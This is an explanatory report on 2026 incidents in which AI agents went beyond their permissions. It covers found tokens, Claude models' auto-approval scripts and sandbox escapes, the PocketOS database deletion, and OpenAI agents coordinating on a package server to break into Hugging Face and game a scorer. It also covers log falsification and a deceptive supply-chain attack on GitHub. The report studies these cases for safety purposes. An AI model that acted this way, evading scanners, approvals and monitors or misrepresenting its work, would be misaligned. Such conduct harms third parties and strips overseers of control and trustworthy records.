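In another case from the same system card, the agent needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to ask a knowledge-base bot a question in a public channel from its user's account. This case is less clear than the GitHub one. Anthropic notes that the agent's broad permissions on that computer were intentional, the account was the user's own, and the question sounds harmless. But colleagues would have seen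 the agent's message as coming from the user.

Staff reported these two cases. Anthropic also used the older Claude Opus 4.5 to monitor roughly 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal engineering work. The monitor found occasional further cases in which the agent aggressively acquired tokens, or used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

While monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the agent lacked the access its task required or when an outage or bug was stopping it. For example, an agent without Slack or GitHub credentials sometimes searched for them in whatever it could reach.

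A user can unintentionally push an agent to search for credentials it was not given. One user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature. The environment lacked the credentials for signing, and the agent said so, which was the right response. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the files for tokens, read the sandbox's code for handling credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

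The complaint gave the agent good reason to check whether it had overlooked a login, but little reason to search the supervising program's memory. The user may have been wrong about the earlier session. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during the episode and found signs that the model represented these actions as risky, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

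OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the company's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. A later model, built to work on its own for very long periods, often kept trying. While working on one problem, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and tried to recover them from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, so the agent disguised the token so that the scanner would not recognize it.

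The agent told the user what it was doing and gave the same explanation in its chain of thought, which suggests it wasn't hiding its actions from the user. But it didn't ask the user to approve the decision, and the scanner had already blocked that token.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that in April 2026 a coding agent used a found token to delete the company's live production database, which customers depended on, along with all the backups stored at the same level. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the GitHub case.

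Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a Cursor agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for testing code, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, in a file unrelated to the job, and deleted the data with a single command to Railway.

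According to Crane, whom The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes at length, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew that it also gave access to everything else the company kept at Railway, including the ability to delete volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known.

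The people who made the token were mistaken about what it could do, and a narrower one would have made the deletion impossible. Railway and PocketOS therefore bear a good part of the blame for the damage. That did not give the agent permission to use the token, since PocketOS had believed it was limited to domains and so plainly did not intend it for managing storage. It is less certain how much the agent could tell about the token's purpose from the file where it found it.

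Unauthorized access was only part of what went wrong in the PocketOS deletion, since an agent with a properly issued storage token could also have deleted the wrong volume. The borrowed token mattered because without it, the agent would have had to stop and tell someone what it was about to do.

According to Crane's subtitle, the agent "confessed in writing", but a model asked to explain itself afterwards will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises taking the story with a grain of salt for this reason, and adds that the data was eventually recovered.

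### Tokens that strangers have left exposed

PocketOS owned the token that its agent misused, so someone at the company could have authorized the agent to use it. An agent's operator can't give that permission when the token belongs to a stranger. Agents with internet access can find strangers' tokens because people publish them by accident, for instance by uploading a configuration file along with their code.

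OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face describes episodes in May in which agents in training used publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens. The break-in, in which agents also used credentials, came two months later.

Only the token's owner, or perhaps the service that issued it, could have given the agent permission. The user and the company training the agent have no more say over a stranger's account than the engineer had over the payroll folder, so the usual advice that the agent should have asked does not help much here.

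Some services publish a demonstration login and invite visitors to try it, but someone who uploads settings containing a token has not invited others to use it. The misplaced GitHub token at Anthropic is an intermediate case. The user who wanted the pull request had no right to lend out a colleague's token, but the colleague could be contacted and worked on the same systems.

### Privileges an agent makes for itself

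An agent can also raise its own privileges without finding someone else's token. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, can ask the user to approve a command before running it. An earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to start another agent with these checks off, but Claude Code blocked the attempt. The model then started the agent with the checks on and wrote a script that automatically approved the new agent's requests.

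This is harder to excuse than using a found token. The approval prompt exists so that a person can decide, and the script answered in that person's place. The agent had also just been refused when it tried to do much the same thing another way, so it didn't have to guess what was allowed.

Anthropic lists several more incidents with earlier versions of the model. In some, the agent searched the internal data of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and for Anthropic's own API. It also edited files without permission, and after one such edit it took steps to keep its changes out of the project's change history. Occasionally the agent made these attempts after the harness had explicitly warned it not to work around the obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, points to another example, from Anthropic's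 later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Mythos made a long, escalating attempt to escape its sandbox and replace its own low permission level with the user's high one.

One of the incidents is more debatable. A safety check blocked Mythos Preview from writing a script that contained a setting for skipping permission checks. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, but then planned a version that omitted the setting and left a place for it, with a comment telling the user to add it when starting the script. The safety check blocked this as well, and the agent wrote a clean script. Anthropic treats the plan as an evasion, though its attempts to put the model's internal activity into words suggested that the model regarded leaving the choice to the user as legitimate. That view has some merit, since the user would have had to add the setting. But the comment would have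 told the user to restore what the safety check had just blocked, rather than asking whether they wanted it.

OpenAI's long-running model gave itself access to the public internet to publish its work. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit on GitHub. The sandbox blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then submitted its result.

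The two sets of instructions did conflict, and an agent could be unsure how to submit an entry. But the contest's organizers were only explaining how entries reach them. They had no authority over what could leave OpenAI's network, and OpenAI had said where the results should go. The sandbox also blocked the other route, which should have removed any doubt. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method, and several later records cite it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the contest probably benefited, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

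After incidents like these, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began logging in to other running machines that belonged to its owner. It also tried machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. "Low severity" is a reasonable description of the outcome, but the agent stayed out of those employees' machines only because its login attempts failed.

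### How often this happens

Anthropic's monitoring flagged attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. It also flagged the model for starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, again in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long job involves many. At that rate, a million completions could include up to a hundred attempts to get around restrictions. The figures exclude anything the monitor missed.

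An automated review of training flagged the agent for raising its own access after a block in about 0.2% of episodes, for instance by getting to a command line from a restricted graphical interface. This figure is higher, but the two percentages are not comparable because an episode is a whole attempt at a task. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions, and says it changed the training several times in response. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports rare attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access to a service.

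Tests before deployment did not predict much of this behavior. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff tested it, but the most concerning behavior came to light only later, in monitored use. OpenAI says its existing evaluations had not captured what its long-running model did. Both companies partly attribute this to the length of real sessions, which is hard to reproduce in tests.

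Anthropic also tested for this problem by altering a computer so that the agent could not complete its task as intended and leaving obvious bait, such as credentials that would get it past a login. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less likely to take the bait than Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 used a colleague's GitHub token in real work. A modest improvement on the test is compatible with that behavior, but it does not show that the model reliably avoids using credentials it was not given.

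The widest collection of cases comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies in the study, which supplied them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

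METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of sandboxes and acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Much of this is out-of-scope access, but METR does not count access separately, so not all 44 incidents necessarily involved it. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of them. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

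The collection does not show how often agents overstep. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they looked interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, probably because Anthropic publishes so much. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

METR's findings on long tasks are closer to a measurement. It found that in some runs that appeared to succeed at tasks that take people many hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. It says that agents "routinely" deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. It knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain lasting power. That fits the narrower reading of o1-preview's use of the management interface, that the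 agent sought control of the host only to complete its task.

### When an agent may fairly use whatever works

Many users would object to an agent that stopped whenever it lacked access. Someone who leaves a job running overnight does not want to find that the agent has been waiting since midnight for a password that was in the project folder. OpenAI says its long-running model is useful because it is persistent, and the company has kept adjusting the new safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. On this view, an agent that uses the password is doing what an able assistant would do, which is to work out what the user would want and act on it.

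This inference is often fair. If the invoicing project's settings contain a password for the test database, the agent should use it to run the tests. The engineer put it there for that kind of work, the database belongs to the project, and a mistake would be easy to undo. Asking first would waste the engineer's time. The Slack case shares some of these features, so it is harder to judge than the others.

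The inference gets weaker the further the use is from the credential's purpose. A destructive step, such as the one at PocketOS, needs much stronger grounds than a harmless query. The inference fails altogether when the credential belongs to someone other than the user, because the user had no right to lend it.

It also fails once someone with the authority to refuse has said no. Here an agent has to tell a refusal from a breakdown. If a tool has crashed, using another tool for the same permitted purpose is usually fine. But if a safety check that must clear each command goes down, the commands have still not been cleared. When this happened to Mythos Preview, it sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to disguise its commands to get around the outage.

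Feedback from Anthropic's staff on the final Mythos Preview provides some evidence about what users want. Its clearest theme was that the model persisted with a task despite obstacles that called for waiting for a person. The staff liked the model and used it widely, and people seldom complain about a shortcut that worked. Still, these heavy users of coding agents considered the persistence a fault.

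Anthropic also made the user's wishes explicit in its tests on altered computers with impossible tasks, using instructions that either encouraged or discouraged workarounds. Opus 4.6 kept using workarounds even when the instructions discouraged them, for example by going through exposed programming interfaces after being told to use only the graphical one. A mistaken guess about the user's wishes may explain some of what these agents did, but not this result. Mythos Preview used workarounds less often and responded better to the instructions.

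## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Their assignment, like o1-preview's in 2024, was to attack one piece of software on OpenAI's own machines and retrieve a flag. This time, about 700 agents worked together on a shortcut that took them outside OpenAI's network.

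Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

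### The test and the package server

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program that has a known vulnerability and runs in a separate container. The agent has to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the vulnerability to gain access, and prove that it works by retrieving a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag by any means other than the vulnerability named in the task would fail. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the named vulnerability could not lead to the flag.

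OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. It relied on the sandbox to contain the agents. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, so the agents got the software packages they needed from a server inside OpenAI's network. This server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory, was one of the few systems the agents could reach, and it could fetch packages from the internet.

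Agents had been misusing the server for months. In May, an agent in training left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files to the server. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections.

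On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym turned their shared credential into an administrator's by exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed credentials. They then created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

OpenAI had two chances to notice what was happening. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through the package server, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. This time the investigators found the unauthorized accounts. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It also replaced the server with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI says its incident-response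 leaders did not yet understand the messages' significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

### A message board and an imaginary check

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), an agent got past the new restrictions and opened a public web page through the package server.

That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the server and found that it could create directories there, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the request and replied in directory names of their own. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents needed no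 technical access beyond what they already had for installing packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. One agent extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The agents could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to get around this check, although Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not run one.

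One agent with a very large budget did much of the organizing and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to get the test to load them. They placed a substitute on the package server, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ever ran it. Others investigated how the scoring program worked. Agents also developed ways to falsify parts of their own activity records, and nearly a hundred tried them on a small scale.

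On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on a rented machine. The application did not ask for a password, and the agents exploited it to take control of its container without permission. Modal's own platform remained secure. The rented machine gave the agents a much more flexible internet connection than the package server did, and they later attacked Hugging Face from it. Also on July 9, agents found leaked credentials for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They kept files, stolen credentials and attack tools there until July 13.

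### Inside Hugging Face

The agent that had started the message board was also the first to suggest looking for Hugging Face credentials. On July 9, it found a Hugging Face dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each access request, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had a login.

At about 9:40 the next morning, another agent found working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14, all in a public dataset, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two. Both accounts give the same time for the discovery, and neither explains why the counts differ. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few dataset owners approved the requests.

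The break-in began early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, so that visitors can preview them. At about 4:40, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing to make a server return some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. After a second agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly.

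Until then, the agents could read files but not run anything. Shortly after 16:00, an agent used a different flaw in the same processing system to run its own commands on one of the production workers, the machines that handle the datasets. Agents then set up a way to send the workers more commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face runs as one system. According to OpenAI, the agents went from the first worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

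At about 1:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. Activity on the board fell sharply, but according to OpenAI's timeline, agents later downloaded a large private CyberGym file from a user's account, connected to Hugging Face's internal network and copied four private code repositories. One agent also changed a private repository and proposed merging the change into Hugging Face's code. The proposal was closed without affecting the company's products.

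Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of them noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one reported this to the board.

Hugging Face first reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

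The agents combined several of the routes described earlier. They wrote messages where the package server allowed it, used credentials that strangers had exposed, and exploited flaws in software belonging to OpenAI, a Modal customer and Hugging Face. No single route got them that far. For example, the exposed credentials gave them access to users' accounts but not to Hugging Face's servers, which they reached by using those accounts to upload a harmful dataset.

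### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It then needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish between an investigator and an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

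When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used. It thought the model could be either a commercial one whose safeguards had been defeated or a freely available one without safeguards, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The agents turned out to have come from a developer's own safety testing, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

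OpenAI didn't know this either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. Agents had taken control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they prompted the investigation that uncovered that chain.

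On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this on July 21. By then, eight days had passed since Hugging Face shut the agents out, and nearly four weeks since agents first took over the package server.

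### The two models

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and collaborate with other agents, and only a few of the company's staff used it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products.

Sol's share was small but not harmless. One Sol agent repeated the attack that ran commands on Hugging Face's workers and obtained temporary credentials from one worker. Two others used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own systems to take rows from private datasets.

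The percentages also do not show which model was more prone to join the attack. Working that out would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long it let them run, and OpenAI withheld some of these figures as commercially sensitive. Sol accounted for 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI later collected from agents in contact with the message board. Sol agents may therefore have been less likely than the others to go from reading the board to joining the attack, but the figures are too rough to establish this.

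### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal the answers, and writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators' main evidence concerns 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8:00 and 9:00 on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined. The investigators had a language model read the transcripts and tag every motive each agent expressed.

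| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
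| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had more than one motive. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model listed the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

The investigators' explanation fits what the agents knew. They could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution. An answer stolen from Hugging Face would have been little use to them, but details of the scorer might have shown them how to get a calculated flag accepted.

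The numbers are less reliable than they look, however. An agent might want the records of earlier attempts because they contained a solution or because they showed how the scorer had judged those attempts, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. The researchers also did not have time to check the tags carefully. The 100 agents were not a random sample either, since all of them joined within one hour, after another agent had found a way in.

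OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier stages better. On July 8, agents were asking on the board for public material about their tests and trying to fetch it from Hugging Face. The two accounts may therefore partly describe different days. OpenAI also reports that agents tried to deceive the scorer, but it does not give this as their reason for attacking Hugging Face. On the evidence so far, the search for answers helps explain why agents became interested in Hugging Face, but their attempts to deceive the scorer better explain why hundreds of them joined the attack on July 11.

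Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for stealing answers and "grader gaming" for tricking the scorer. The difference matters for prevention. A developer who thought the agents were after answers might put the answers somewhere safer, but that would not have stopped agents that had already calculated their own.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, and later became one of the main coordinators, hoped to find records of other agents' attempts, which might contain something new even if the attempts had all failed. The chief organizer of the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the test. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

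Two-thirds of the sampled agents at Hugging Face expressed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and some gathered access before they knew what they would do with it. This is closer to the power-seeking predicted by instrumental convergence than anything done by o1-preview, which used its control of the host for only one challenge. But the investigators found that most of this behavior was meant to pass a test. The attempt failed, since by July 13 the agents still had no general method of deceiving the scorer they imagined.

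### The outside investigation and its limits

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between July 30 and August 16. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They spoke to nine researchers there and examined about 1,300 transcripts and the message board.

On the first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that had used the board, including some they already had. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely sender of 6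 more. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' behavior in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behavior. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could not test OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier that depended on a rare combination of circumstances.

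OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their decisions about editing and redactions were influenced by the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

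The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a misleading description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

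These limits affect some findings more than others, and the sequence of events is the best supported. OpenAI's logs and the agents' transcripts put the main steps on July 11 within minutes of each other, and Hugging Face separately recorded an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset and spread through its clusters that weekend. The accounts are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies. The findings about motive are weaker because they rest on one model's reading of what other agents, in some cases its own copies, wrote.

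## Other 2026 cases in which agents entered real outside systems

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task. In most of the other intrusions that came to light in 2026, it is harder to say what the agent thought it was doing. Clearer instructions about the target might have stopped an agent that mistook a real company for its test target, but they won't stop one that takes a shortcut by breaking into a company it knows is outside the test.

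### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had contacted two of the three by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

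All six runs were capture-the-flag tests in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The prompts told the agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. The prompts also didn't limit where the agent could look for the flag. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity) that Anthropic uses with its released models.

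In one test, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the agent had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognized that the company was real but continued anyway.

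An internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It treated what it found as simulated until it noticed that the application ran in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It then concluded that the application was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Claude Mythos 5 went to much more trouble. It read that its target would install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to do this and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for a free number and then for money to buy one. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number.

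The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials to the agent. The agent used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package, and the session ran out of time while the agent was preparing another.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic staff found this fourth case in August, while collecting records for METR to investigate, in a set of transcripts that the company's search had missed. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others and does not consider it more severe. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

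### Whether Mythos 5 made a mistake

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had treated the real internet as part of the simulation they had been told about. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

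The PyPI case changed Anthropic's view the most. Early in the run, the agent noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the agent could have recognized that the systems were real. They showed each piece of output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of cases.

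They also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, after roughly 1,400 actions.

The researchers added signs that the internet was real and re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit. It now said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, much as before. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a line unambiguously identified a host as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

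If the agent had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed what it did as well as what it said. But its response to the unambiguous line suggests that it was not wholly indifferent to whether its targets were real. Most plausibly, Mythos 5 made a convenient mistake and did very little to check whether it was right. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. These experiments used edited transcripts, and other language models graded most of the answers, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

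The second analysis also changes the understanding of the other two cases that Anthropic studied closely. The research model had tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. Companies hire testers to attack their real systems, so an agent can know that a target is real without knowing that it is off limits. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This supports the view that it made a mistake about scope, though a careless one, since it almost never questioned its assumption.

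### Other models in Irregular's tests

Irregular's environment caused the same problem for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. As in Anthropic's tests, the model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The agent exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

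OpenAI says the agent mistook the site for part of the simulation. That may well be right, but OpenAI quotes none of the agent's reasoning and relies partly on Irregular's investigation. Anthropic's first account was similar, but it changed after a closer look at the transcripts.

Irregular has also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed undesired behavior by their agents. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* names Muse Spark as the Meta model involved. Neither article describes the agents' reasoning, which readers would need to tell a mistake from a shortcut.

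### Live internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

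Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so counting actions overstates how widespread the behavior was.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It tried to get malicious code into a public GitHub project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

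It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them containing malicious code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Sol also put a server with attack code on the public internet, but the setup did not work.

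The internet connection was open to the agents, so none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut the runs down within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases little besides human vigilance prevented harm.

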